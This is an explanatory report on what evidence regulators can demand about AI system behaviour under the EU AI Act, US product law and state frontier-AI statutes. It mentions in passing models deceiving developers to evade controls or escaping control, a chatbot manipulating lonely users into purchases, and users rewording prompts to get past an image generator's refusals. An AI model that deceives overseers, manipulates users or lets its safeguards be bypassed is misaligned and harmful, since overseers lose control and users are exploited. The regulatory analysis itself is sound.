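# What evidence of AI system behaviour regulators can demand under product-safety law

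## Product-safety law and how it reaches AI systems

Product-safety law sets safety requirements for the products companies sell, and lets a public authority check those products, restrict their sale or have them recalled. It covers toys, lifts, pacemakers and cars, and in the European Union it now also covers many AI systems. A product-safety authority can act on a risk before anyone is harmed, whereas liability law mostly works through courts that award damages afterwards. The authority therefore needs evidence of how a product behaves, both in its intended use and in foreseeable misuse. How early it gets that evidence depends largely on how the regime is structured.

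### Three forms of regime

In the United States, makers of the riskiest medical devices, such as replacement heart valves, must send their test and clinical data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may not sell the device until the agency approves it. Many moderate-risk devices go through an easier process, in which the maker shows the FDA that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. In both cases the FDA receives data without first having to suspect a problem, because the maker cannot sell the device without submitting data.

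Under most EU product law, the maker tests the product, compiles a technical file (the documents on its design, testing and risks) and declares that the product meets the law. For many products, no outsider reads the file before the first sale. An authority can ask for it afterwards, and the maker must have it ready.

Under American vehicle law, manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicles in advance. The agency's power lies mainly in investigating suspected defects and ordering recalls, which it can do even when a vehicle meets every standard. This matters for driving software because the standards do not cover much of its behaviour. The evidence in defect investigations comes mainly from how vehicles perform on the road.

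Few countries use only one form of product-safety regulation. The FDA also oversees recalls. The EU relies heavily on declarations, but it requires approval for each type of car before sale.

### The EU model in order

EU product laws set requirements in general terms, such as that a machine must not injure its operator or that a high-risk AI system must be accurate and robust enough for its purpose. European standards bodies then write technical standards that turn these requirements into methods and limits. When the EU's Official Journal cites one of these standards, it becomes a harmonised standard. A maker who follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities accept that the product meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A maker may choose not to follow the standard, but must then show in some other way that its product meets the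 requirements.

The next step before sale is conformity assessment, the procedure that shows that the product meets the requirements. Sometimes the maker carries it out alone, and sometimes it must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated to assess conformity. The maker then affixes the CE marking, which is its own statement that the product conforms, not an authority's approval.

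Once a product is on the market, a public body called the market surveillance authority becomes responsible for checking it. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 gives the authority general powers to demand documents, inspect premises, take samples and order corrections. It can also order a withdrawal, which stops further supply, or a recall, which covers products that users already have. Because software can't be physically returned, the AI Act's definition of recall also includes taking a system out of service or disabling it, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

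Under the AI Act, the provider is the person or company that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether for a fee or for free. The deployer is the person or organisation, such as a hospital or an employer, that uses the system under its own authority for its work. The provider must supply most of the evidence about design and testing, but the deployer is often the first to see what happens in daily use.

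A company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, and the original provider must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give targeted access for testing. The original provider does not have these duties if it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

### How the AI Act applies the model to software

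The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It follows product-safety law's sequence from requirements to recall, with two large adjustments. First, its requirements protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so a hiring tool that discriminates can fail them even if it injures nobody. Second, because software changes after sale, the Act defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

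The EU AI Act applies to providers outside the EU if they place a system on the EU market, or if people in the EU use the system's output. It does not apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. An authority therefore has no general right under the Act to observe a system during this period, and learns about it mostly from records that the provider must keep for the finished product. The Act still covers a finished system that a company uses only in-house, because supplying a system for one's own use in the EU counts as putting it into service.

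The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The Act bans some practices, places heavy duties on high-risk systems, requires transparency from some others and leaves the rest largely unregulated. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, technical documentation and conformity assessment. A system can be classified as high-risk in two ways.

One route into the AI Act's high-risk category is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes sorting job applicants, scoring exams, assessing credit and identifying people remotely by their biometric data. A provider whose system is in a listed area may still conclude that it poses no significant risk and so falls outside the category. The provider must write down that assessment before sale and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

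The other route to high-risk status is through Annex I, a list of existing product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of those laws, or is itself such a product, and the law in question requires third-party assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) narrowed this route. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that only makes a lift more efficient is therefore excluded, unless its failure would endanger people. This exception matters because, without it, a provider could determine whether its system was high-risk by how it described the product.

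Annex I also has two sections, which determine the law an inspector will use. For products in Section A, such as medical devices, the high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside the sector's own law. For products in Section B, which include cars and aircraft, almost none of the Act applies directly, and the requirements are to be added to sector law over time. The 2026 Regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Article 74, which contains the Act's special powers over data and source code, is not among those provisions. As the text reads, an inspector who examines a factory robot will have to rely on the general powers of market surveillance and whatever machinery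 law adds to them.

### Why general-purpose models have separate rules

The method described so far depends on a system's intended purpose, and the Act defines performance as the system's ability to achieve that purpose. A general-purpose AI model is hard to assess this way because it can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many different systems. The same model may be used in a homework helper, a CV sorter and a coding agent, and its developer may not know about some of them. The companies that build on the model usually cannot see how it was trained.

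So the Act regulates the model separately from the systems built on it. Every provider of such a model must meet documentation duties, with exemptions for some open-source models. Providers whose models pose systemic risk must also evaluate them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk where training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Models do not undergo conformity assessment or carry CE marking. Their providers can rely on a code of practice to show compliance, but the European Parliament and Council point out in the 2026 text that a code gives no presumption of conformity.

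The Commission alone enforces these rules, through its AI Office, and its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their availability and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

A company that builds a high-risk product on top of a model is the provider of that product and must still provide the full set of evidence, although only the model's developer may have much of it. The Act therefore requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the product's provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from this duty unless the component is a general-purpose model.

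### What applies now and what is still to come

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council moved the dates, citing delays in standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. The amending Regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The table gives the resulting calendar as of early December 2026.

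| Date | What starts to apply | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy duties and the first eight prohibited practices | Applies |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers; deadline for states to name their authorities | Applies, though many states missed the deadline |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application: market surveillance of AI systems, most transparency duties, Commission enforcement against model providers, the AI Office's supervision of certain systems | Applies |
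| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 | Applies |
| 2 August 2027 | Compliance date for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025; deadline for Commission acts that limit overlap between the AI Act and Section A product laws | To come |
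| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses | To come |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products; matching requirements in machinery law | To come |
| 2 August 2030 | Final compliance date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | To come |

A system already on the market before whichever of the two high-risk dates applies to it stays outside the new rules until its design changes significantly. The same exemption covers later units of the same type and model, provided at least one unit was lawfully sold before that date. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 might therefore never need a technical file under the Act. In practice, few software products go unchanged for long, so much will depend on what counts as a significant change, which the Regulation does not define.

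The deferral also weakens some provisions that already formally apply. The duty to report serious incidents is in the market surveillance chapter, which has applied since August 2026. But the duty covers high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply yet. An authority probably could not enforce the duty until those rules apply.

Today, an authority can use only the Act's prohibitions, its transparency duties, its rules for general-purpose models and any other product law that covers the item. The Act leaves other consumer and product-safety law intact, so AI software that qualifies as a medical device already has to satisfy the EU's medical-device rules.

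The newest prohibition, the ban on intimate imagery, depends most directly on evidence of behaviour. A provider breaches it if producing such imagery is the system's purpose. A provider also breaches it if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result, obtainable without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. An investigator would have to test whether the output can be reproduced and whether the safeguards hold when users try to get round them. These product-testing questions arise now, a year before the high-risk rules start. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

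### Who supervises which system

National market surveillance authorities supervise AI systems by default. The 2026 Regulation gives the AI Office, which is legally the Commission, exclusive competence over two groups of systems and lets it act as their market surveillance authority.

The first group consists of systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or corporate group that developed the model, such as a chatbot from the firm that trained its model. National authorities remain responsible for four kinds of system in this group: those related to Annex I products, those for critical infrastructure, those for the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The second group consists of systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act.

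A national authority supervises a recruitment tool that a small firm builds on another company's model. If the model's developer sold the same tool, the AI Office would supervise it instead. But the Office supervises deployers only if they belong to the provider's own group, so an unrelated employer using the tool would still be supervised by its national authority. In a single investigation, the AI Office could then be responsible for the test records and the national authority for the employer's logs.

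The Regulation is meant to connect supervision by the AI Office with supervision by national authorities. Providers under the Office's supervision will send it their serious-incident reports, and the Office must pass the relevant information to the authority of the state where the provider or its representative is located. A national authority that suspects a breach by such a provider can ask the Office to intervene, giving its reasons. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will. Where systems under the Office's supervision need third-party assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and delegates the work to notified bodies.

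All this depends on national authorities, and many member states have not finished setting them up. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek press report from November, counted 16 member states that had missed the August 2025 deadline. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had named no authority, and the other ten had made provisional choices that still needed formal approval. ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reports that Liisa Pakosta, Estonia's minister for digital affairs, blamed her country's delay partly on the EU's rewriting of the rules. She would prefer a single supervisor at EU level. The 2026 Regulation only partly provides for this, and for most systems from independent developers, the power to demand evidence still depends on having a national authority in place.

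## Evidence of behaviour, of intent and of company policy

Suppose a company sells a generative image editor. Users find that rewording a prompt makes it undress real people in photographs, although the company trained the model to refuse and never advertised this use. Whether the company has broken the law and which records an investigator should ask for both depend on what the authority must prove.

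Under a rule about intent, the investigator looks at the purpose for which the company marketed the product, and the advertisements probably clear the company. Under a rule about behaviour, the investigator checks whether the prompt works repeatedly and what safeguards were in place against it. Under a rule about company policy, the investigator compares the company's public promises with its conduct. If the company promised to test for this behaviour before release and skipped the test, it is in breach even if the model would have passed.

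| What the rule is about | What proves a breach | What a regulator would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | An unsafe or prohibited result in foreseeable use, often together with inadequate safeguards | Access to the system, test results, logs, complaints, records of fixes |
| What its maker meant | A prohibited purpose | Instructions, advertisements, store listings, sales material, design documents |
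| Whether the company published and followed a safety policy | A missing policy, a promised step not taken, or a false statement about either | Every version of the policy, records of each promised step, internal findings to set against public statements |

Most regimes combine evidence of behaviour, intent and company policy. American vehicle regulators come about as close as any to relying on behaviour alone, since they can sometimes prove a defect just from failures on the road. The AI Act's high-risk rules will require an accurate and robust system, but also a documented process for managing risk. In *The European Union's AI Settlement*, the lawyer Gauci argues that the duties that constrain providers most are those an authority can audit, such as risk plans, quality systems and technical files. If he is right, much of the evidence under the Act will concern how a provider works, even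 where the legal requirement concerns the product.

### The two tests in the intimate-imagery ban

The AI Act's ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material contains one rule about intent and one about behaviour. The Commission had not proposed the ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council and Parliament each proposed a version in March 2026, and the final text sets out the conditions in more detail than either. The ban also covers ordinary image generators, although Mayer Brown (2026) uses its common label, a ban on "nudifier" apps.

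Some facts need proof whichever test the authority uses. For intimate imagery, the output must realistically show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The European Parliament and Council say in the recitals that the ban does not cover cartoonish depictions or realistic pictures that leave the intimate parts covered. The ban followed an outcry over Grok, the chatbot on the platform X. Some of the images that helped to prompt it would probably not have breached it, such as the fake pictures of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini that UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* mentions.

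The conditions for child sexual abuse material differ. Wholly synthetic material counts, so an investigator does not have to identify a real child, and consent is irrelevant.

#### Intended purpose

Where the authority alleges that generating such material is the system's intended purpose, the evidence is mostly commercial: website text, app-store listings, advertisements, tutorials and price lists. The authority must also show that the product generates the material, but it does not need a failure rate, and the provider cannot use the quality of its filters as a defence.

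Investigators have to collect this evidence quickly because a provider can rewrite a web page in minutes, which makes copies held by app stores and advertising networks useful. The Brussels Times reported that, on the day the ban began, the Commission sent information requests under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. The Commission asked how the companies had assessed and reduced the risk of such apps spreading, so the replies may reveal more about the platforms' procedures than about any one app.

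The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still reachable that day, according to UA.News. Cases against sites that openly advertise this function should be easy to prove, but finding the operator and enforcing an order is probably harder.

A tool for making explicit images of real people can be lawful if those people consent. The recitals call for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent. An authority would therefore ask for the consent records. A box the user ticks to claim permission would be weak evidence.

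#### Foreseeable and reproducible output

If the product has an innocent purpose, the authority has to establish four things:

- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions made the output reasonably foreseeable. Relevant evidence includes explicit images in the training data, a feature for editing uploaded photographs, earlier complaints, and the provider's own red-team reports, which record deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave. After the publicity about Grok, the provider of an image editor could hardly claim that nobody saw this coming.
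- The output is reproducible. A screenshot is a lead, but it could be a forgery or come from another product. Because generative systems can give different results for the same prompt, an investigator should record the version, settings and exact inputs, repeat the attempt, and note how often it succeeds.
- The output does not require significant technical modification. Rewording a prompt is clearly not a modification of that kind, and retraining the model on explicit images probably is. Deleting a filter from an open-source release lies somewhere between them, and evidence of the skill, time and computing power needed would help to settle it.
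- The provider lacked reasonable and adequate safeguards. The authority would ask what measures existed on the relevant date, how the provider tested them, and what it did when people reported misuse.

The safeguards will probably cause the most argument. The European Parliament and Council list examples, including data cleaning, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and abuse detection. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. An authority therefore needs evidence about both the product and comparable ones. A provider that copied a filter other providers use without testing it would have trouble demonstrating that it works well enough.

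The Regulation sets no maximum failure rate. If a safeguard fails once in 10,000 attempts and users make a million attempts, about 100 prohibited images get through. The provider and the people in those images might disagree about whether that is reliable prevention. The provider must also have measures for correcting misuse that it observes or hears about from others, so complaint records and repair dates can matter even if the filter seemed to work well on release.

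After an open-source release, the provider may no longer be able to see or change the copies in use. According to the recitals, whether a corrective measure is reasonable depends partly on the release strategy. A company that runs its model through a website can monitor misuse and block it centrally, so an authority can ask more of that company.

#### Testing without committing the offence

Testers who reproduce a prohibited output may be creating criminal material. For child sexual abuse material, the recitals recognise red-teaming and evaluation to check compliance as a legitimate use, but the exception depends on whether national law provides a defence. A private laboratory would need to settle that question before it starts. For adult imagery, testers could submit photographs of consenting volunteers without any proof of consent. The output would be lawful, and the test would still show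 whether the system generates such images for someone who has no permission.

#### Purpose on the user's side

Deployers breach the ban only if they use a system in order to make the prohibited material, including by getting round its safeguards, and not if the material appears by accident. Prompts, uploaded photographs and repeated attempts would be the obvious evidence of that purpose. The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images* described this rule as applying to anyone who uses an app to make such images. However, the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, so a private individual who makes one is more likely to face criminal law than the Act's ban.

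### Objective or effect

An older prohibition, which has applied since February 2025, treats intent and behaviour as alternatives. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the "objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

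If a companion chatbot presses lonely users to keep buying upgrades, an authority trying to prove that this was the objective would look for design documents, internal targets and the signal used to train the model. Records showing that the company rewarded the model for every purchase and told staff to make refusal feel like a betrayal would be strong evidence.

To prove the effect, the authority has to know what users would have done without the technique. Spending records show that people paid, but not why. The best evidence may be the company's own A/B tests, in which it randomly assigns users to different versions and compares what they do. An authority could rarely run such an experiment itself.

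The word "effect" means the authority doesn't have to prove intent, and under recital 29 it need not show that the provider or deployer intended significant harm. It must instead prove causation, which may be harder. An investigator can see the prohibited result in an intimate image, but a manipulative message can look like any other sales pitch until someone measures its effect on people. Even if the authority proves the objective, some of this difficulty remains, because it must separately show that harm occurred or was likely.

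The word "purposefully" also leaves room for dispute. A provider may argue that its model learned manipulative behaviour in training and that nobody designed it. The Commission published guidelines on the Act's prohibited practices in 2025, but DLA Piper (2025) points out that they are not binding.

### Why intended purpose comes from published words

The AI Act defines an AI system's intended purpose by the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. An investigator can therefore establish that purpose from documents, without proving what an executive was thinking.

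Judging a system's intended purpose by what the provider says about it avoids having to decide whose intention matters, since the company's engineers, sales staff and directors may all have wanted different things from the product. It also gives whoever carries out the conformity assessment, which takes place before sale, a fixed description to assess the system against. Buyers rely on the same description when they decide where to use the system. A provider cannot narrow the purpose later by claiming that it privately meant less than its sales team promised. If the terms of service forbid use in hiring but a sales presentation shows the chatbot ranking job applicants, the presentation still counts as evidence of the intended purpose.

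American medical-device law uses a wider range of evidence to establish a device's intended use. Under the FDA's regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, intended use refers to the "objective intent" of those responsible for the device's labelling. The agency can infer this intent from their statements, the device's design and the circumstances of its distribution. A maker's knowledge that doctors use the device for something else does not by itself show that the maker intends that use.

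The weakness of relying on published words is that the provider chooses them. Annex III covers systems intended for the uses it lists. A provider may know that many employers use its chatbot to rank applicants, yet never present it for that purpose. Under the Act's text, the chatbot then appears to stay outside the high-risk category. Each employer that uses it this way may instead take on the provider's duties, even though the employer did not build the model and may have no right to the original provider's help.

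Reasonably foreseeable misuse limits what a provider can achieve with wording. The term means use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Behaviour can be foreseeable even if the manual warns against it. To judge what was foreseeable, an authority can look at support tickets, usage statistics, incidents with similar products and trials with ordinary users. Once the high-risk rules apply, providers of high-risk systems will have to assess the risks of such misuse. But foreseeable misuse does not by itself put a system in the high-risk category, so a provider that states a narrow purpose may never have to make the assessment.

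#### Safety components

The 2026 definition of a safety component gives the provider's description a similar role for AI in physical products. The European Parliament and Council state in the recitals that the provider determines whether preventing or reducing risk is an intended purpose. Software does not have a safety function merely because it is part of a regulated product.

Software sold for another purpose can still qualify as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. Proving this takes evidence of what happens when the software fails. If a provider sells AI for lift doors as a way to shorten waiting times, the sales brochure would be of little use to either side. An authority would use fault analysis, accident records and tests in which engineers disable a sensor to show that the doors could close on a passenger.

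The general definition covers failures that endanger people or property, but the provision that overrides the exclusion for efficiency and convenience software refers only to health and safety. A provider could therefore argue that convenience software stays outside the category if its failure would damage property but hurt nobody. Authorities will not apply these classification rules to products until 2 August 2028, so the point may remain open for some time.

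### State laws on frontier-AI policies

Some American states regulate company policy for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

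SB 53 requires these developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The term is limited to risks such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, judges its safeguards before release, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft.

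A developer can breach SB 53 by failing to publish a required document, follow its own framework or report a critical safety incident, or by making a materially false or misleading statement about these matters. California's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test every new model for help with biological weapons, and that a named committee will review the results before release. The Attorney General would need the version of the framework in force on the release date, the laboratory's report and the committee's minutes. If there is no report, the developer has broken its promise, even if the model is harmless. The developer has not broken that promise if it took every step and the model still helps someone build a weapon. A promise of only "appropriate" testing would be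 much harder to break.

SB 53's rule against false statements excuses a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. An investigator would therefore want internal test results, messages and drafts that show what the company knew when it made the statement. State of mind can matter more here than it does for intended purpose under the AI Act. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years.

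SB 53 also requires some evidence of behaviour. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer that fails to report an incident breaches the statute, but the incident itself does not prove a breach. The statute gives the state no routine power to test models.

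New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Enforcing that ban would have required evidence about the model's capabilities and safeguards. The final version follows California's approach and relies on published frameworks and incident reports, but with a shorter reporting period of 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes the same policy-based approach.

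### The case for each approach

A rule about intent is easy to enforce when the purpose is obvious, and an authority can act before anyone is hurt. It also protects people who make general tools from liability for everything a customer does with them. But a provider can evade it by carefully wording its stated purpose. The intimate-imagery ban deals with this by adding a test of foreseeable output. A provider that deletes the word "undress" from its website and keeps the function may escape the intended-purpose test, but it still has to defend its safeguards.

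A rule about behaviour fits the harm better, since a victim suffers the same injury whatever the provider intended. An outsider can sometimes collect the evidence without the company's help. But someone has to decide which inputs are fair, how many failures are too many and which version to test. Such a rule could also punish a careful provider for one very rare failure, unless it allows for reasonable safeguards.

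The main argument for rules about company policy is that general-purpose models have too many uses for a product test to cover. An engineer can test a brake at known speeds and loads against a fixed stopping distance, but a language model accepts almost any request, and people find new uses for it after release. A low failure rate on medical questions does not show how the model handles a request to write malware, and its behaviour may change when another company connects it to outside tools. On this view, regulators should examine how the developer looks for dangers and decides whether to release the model. The approach also suits catastrophic risks, because nobody can safely test a model by letting it help with an attack, and waiting for failures in use is unacceptable.

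This is a good argument against certifying a general-purpose model as safe for everything, but a weaker one against all product tests. The intimate-imagery ban covers one kind of output, so an authority can test an image generator for that output without examining every use. Lawmakers could take the same approach to other harms that investigators can recognise and reproduce.

Lawmakers have to name a harm before they can ban it, and they may not name it until it has happened. The Journal dates the rise in Grok's undressing images to the beginning of 2026, about eleven months before the ban took effect. In the meantime, Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into X. A policy rule could have required developers to look for such a problem before release, but only if the problem fell within the rule's scope. SB 53 would not have helped, because it concerns catastrophic risks.

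Policy rules also let the developer set much of the standard by which the state will judge it. A company that promises less has less to breach, so the law may discourage the specific promises that are most useful as evidence. Required topics and penalties for false statements reduce this problem, but a regulator with no power to test the model still depends heavily on the developer's account of it. The EU's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk go further than requiring policy documents, because they also let the Commission evaluate the model itself.

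## The technical file and what it cannot prove

An authority that examines a high-risk AI system will usually start with the technical file, which the provider must compile before sale and keep up to date. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, the provider must use the file to demonstrate that the system meets the high-risk requirements and to give authorities and notified bodies enough clear information to check this themselves.

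No provider needs this file until the high-risk rules apply to its system, in December 2027 at the earliest. Before then, an authority can demand a technical file for AI software only if another law requires one, as the medical-device rules do. Once both sets of rules apply, the maker of an AI medical device will compile a single file covering both.

Small and medium-sized companies, and the slightly larger firms that EU law calls small mid-caps, may give the same information on a simplified form. The Commission must draw up this form, and notified bodies must accept it. An examiner may therefore get less detail from a start-up than from a large company whose system carries the same risk.

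### The contents of the file

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists nine points. The table shows which claim about the system's behaviour each point supports and what evidence would contradict that claim.

| Item in Annex IV | Claim about behaviour | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description: purpose, version, hardware, links to other systems, user interface, instructions | This version does this job in this setting | Sales material for other jobs; customers using it in a setting the provider left out |
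| 2(a). Development steps, including bought-in models and tools | The provider knows which parts produce the behaviour | Invoices or software records for a component missing from the file |
| 2(b). Design: logic, aims, assumptions, trade-offs | The system decides on the stated grounds | Outputs that change with a factor it supposedly ignores |
| 2(c). Architecture and computing resources | The parts fit together in the stated way | An extra processing step in the running system |
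| 2(d). Data: origin, selection, labelling, cleaning | The system learned from examples that suit the people it will assess | Groups who barely appear in the data; labels that repeat old prejudice |
| 2(e). Human oversight | A person can understand an output and overrule it | Trials in which users accept planted errors |
| 2(f). Planned changes | The system will still comply after expected updates | Worse results after such an update |
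| 2(g). Validation and testing | The system reached the stated performance | A repeat test with a different result; a test missing from the file |
| 2(h). Cybersecurity | The system withstands tampering | A successful attack |
| 3. Capabilities, limits, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable side effects | The system works this well for these people and fails in these ways | Complaints about a failure the provider did not list |
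| 4. Reasons for the choice of performance measures | A good score means good decisions | High scores alongside bad decisions |
| 5. Risk management | The provider found the foreseeable dangers and reduced them | A well-known danger with no entry |
| 6. Changes over the system's life | The system in use is the one in the file | A release with no entry |
| 7. Harmonised standards, or the solutions used instead | The system meets the requirements those standards cover | A standard the provider applied only in part but listed as applied in full |
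| 8. EU declaration of conformity | The system meets every requirement, on the provider's word | Proof of any breach |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | The provider will notice failures in use | Complaints that never reached the people doing the monitoring |

Only a few of these items contain measurements of what the system did. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the checks an assessor might make into controls, which are procedures, documents and safeguards, and tests, which measure behaviour under set conditions. Five of its seven checks for technical robustness are tests, but all seven for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over. A provider could probably pass all the oversight checks without measuring how often a recruiter notices a wrong score.

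Point 2(b) is useful to investigators because it requires the provider to state what the system is designed to optimise for, and the reasons and assumptions behind the design. A tool trained to predict which applicants past managers hired, for example, will optimise for agreement with those managers, which may be a poor guide to who does the job well. Investigators can also test a clear design statement. If the provider writes that home address plays no part in the score, changing only the address on a CV should not change the score.

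Under point 2(g), the file must contain test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. Because all reports are required, a provider that ran twelve tests and filed only the ten with good results has an incomplete file. The signatures give the authority named people to question.

Point 3 requires the provider to give accuracy figures for the specific groups on whom the system is meant to be used, as well as an overall figure. Suppose a tool correctly reads 70% of CVs from applicants with foreign qualifications, who make up a tenth of all applicants, and 97% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is about 94%, and a reader who saw only that number would miss the problem. Point 4 requires the provider to explain why its performance metrics suit the system.

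Point 5 requires a detailed description of the risk management system. A provider could take this to mean a description of its method and leave out the risk register, in which staff record each danger and what they did about it. An examiner who wants the register may have to ask for it separately.

### Quality-system records, retention and hand-over

Providers of high-risk systems will also need a quality management system, a set of written policies, procedures and instructions for how the company works. The European Commission's *Article 17* page lists procedures for controlling the system's design, testing it and managing later modifications. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, adds supplier management and the handling of failures to meet requirements. It describes prEN 18286, a draft European standard for quality management systems that is meant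 to become a harmonised standard.

These records show whether the company did what it planned. If the test plan lists twenty tests and the technical file contains eighteen reports, the company has to explain the two missing reports. Minutes and sign-off sheets can show who knew about a bad result before release. None of this shows that the plan was good, because a company can follow a poor test plan perfectly.

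Article 18 will require the provider to keep the technical file, the quality-system documents and the declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The same applies to any decisions a notified body has issued. Member states must also make rules to keep these documents available if a provider goes bankrupt or closes. A long period suits harms that surface slowly, such as a pattern of discrimination that becomes visible only after many rejected applicants compare their experiences. But Article 18 doesn't list old copies of the software or the model, so an examiner in 2036 could have a full description of a system that nobody can run any more.

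Under Article 21, a provider must, on reasoned request, give an authority all the information and documentation necessary to demonstrate conformity, in a language the authority can easily understand. It must also give access to the system's automatic logs if it controls them. Because the wording favours documents that support the provider's case, the provider could argue that an engineer's email doubting the test results isn't "necessary to demonstrate" anything. The authority might then have to fall back on its general powers under market surveillance law. Like the duty to compile the file, Article 21 takes effect only with the high-risk rules.

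For some systems, an outside body examines both the technical file and the quality system before sale, following the procedure on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page.

### Following one risk through the file

An examiner with limited time can learn more by following one risk from start to finish than by reading every page. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for the makers of recruitment tools. The evidence they suggest for a scoring tool includes ablation tests, in which engineers remove one attribute from a CV and see whether the score changes.

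Take an invented tool that scores CVs from 0 to 100 against a job description, using a language model from another company. Recruiters see only applicants who score 60 or more. The examiner wants to know whether the tool marks people down for career breaks, which would hurt many women returning from parental leave. In a sound file, the trail might run like this:

1. **Risk register.** Entry 14 reads: "Career breaks may lower the score; mainly affects women and carers." The provider rates the risk as high and names the engineer responsible for it.
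2. **Design choice.** The design specification for version 2.3 refers to entry 14. The software will delete employment dates before the model sees the CV, leaving the jobs, the skills and the total length of experience.
3. **Test.** The test plan calls for 1,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except that one of each pair has an 18-month break. Before running it, the provider sets a limit: the break may push no more than 2% of applicants below 60.
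4. **Result.** A signed report on version 2.3, dated before release, gives a figure of 1.1%, or 11 applicants. The raw scores are attached.
5. **Remaining risk.** The provider warns recruiters in the instructions that a cover letter can still reveal a break, and its monitoring plan includes a monthly check for this.

At each step the examiner can compare one document with another, to check that the raw scores produce the 1.1% figure and that the instructions the provider ships contain the warning.

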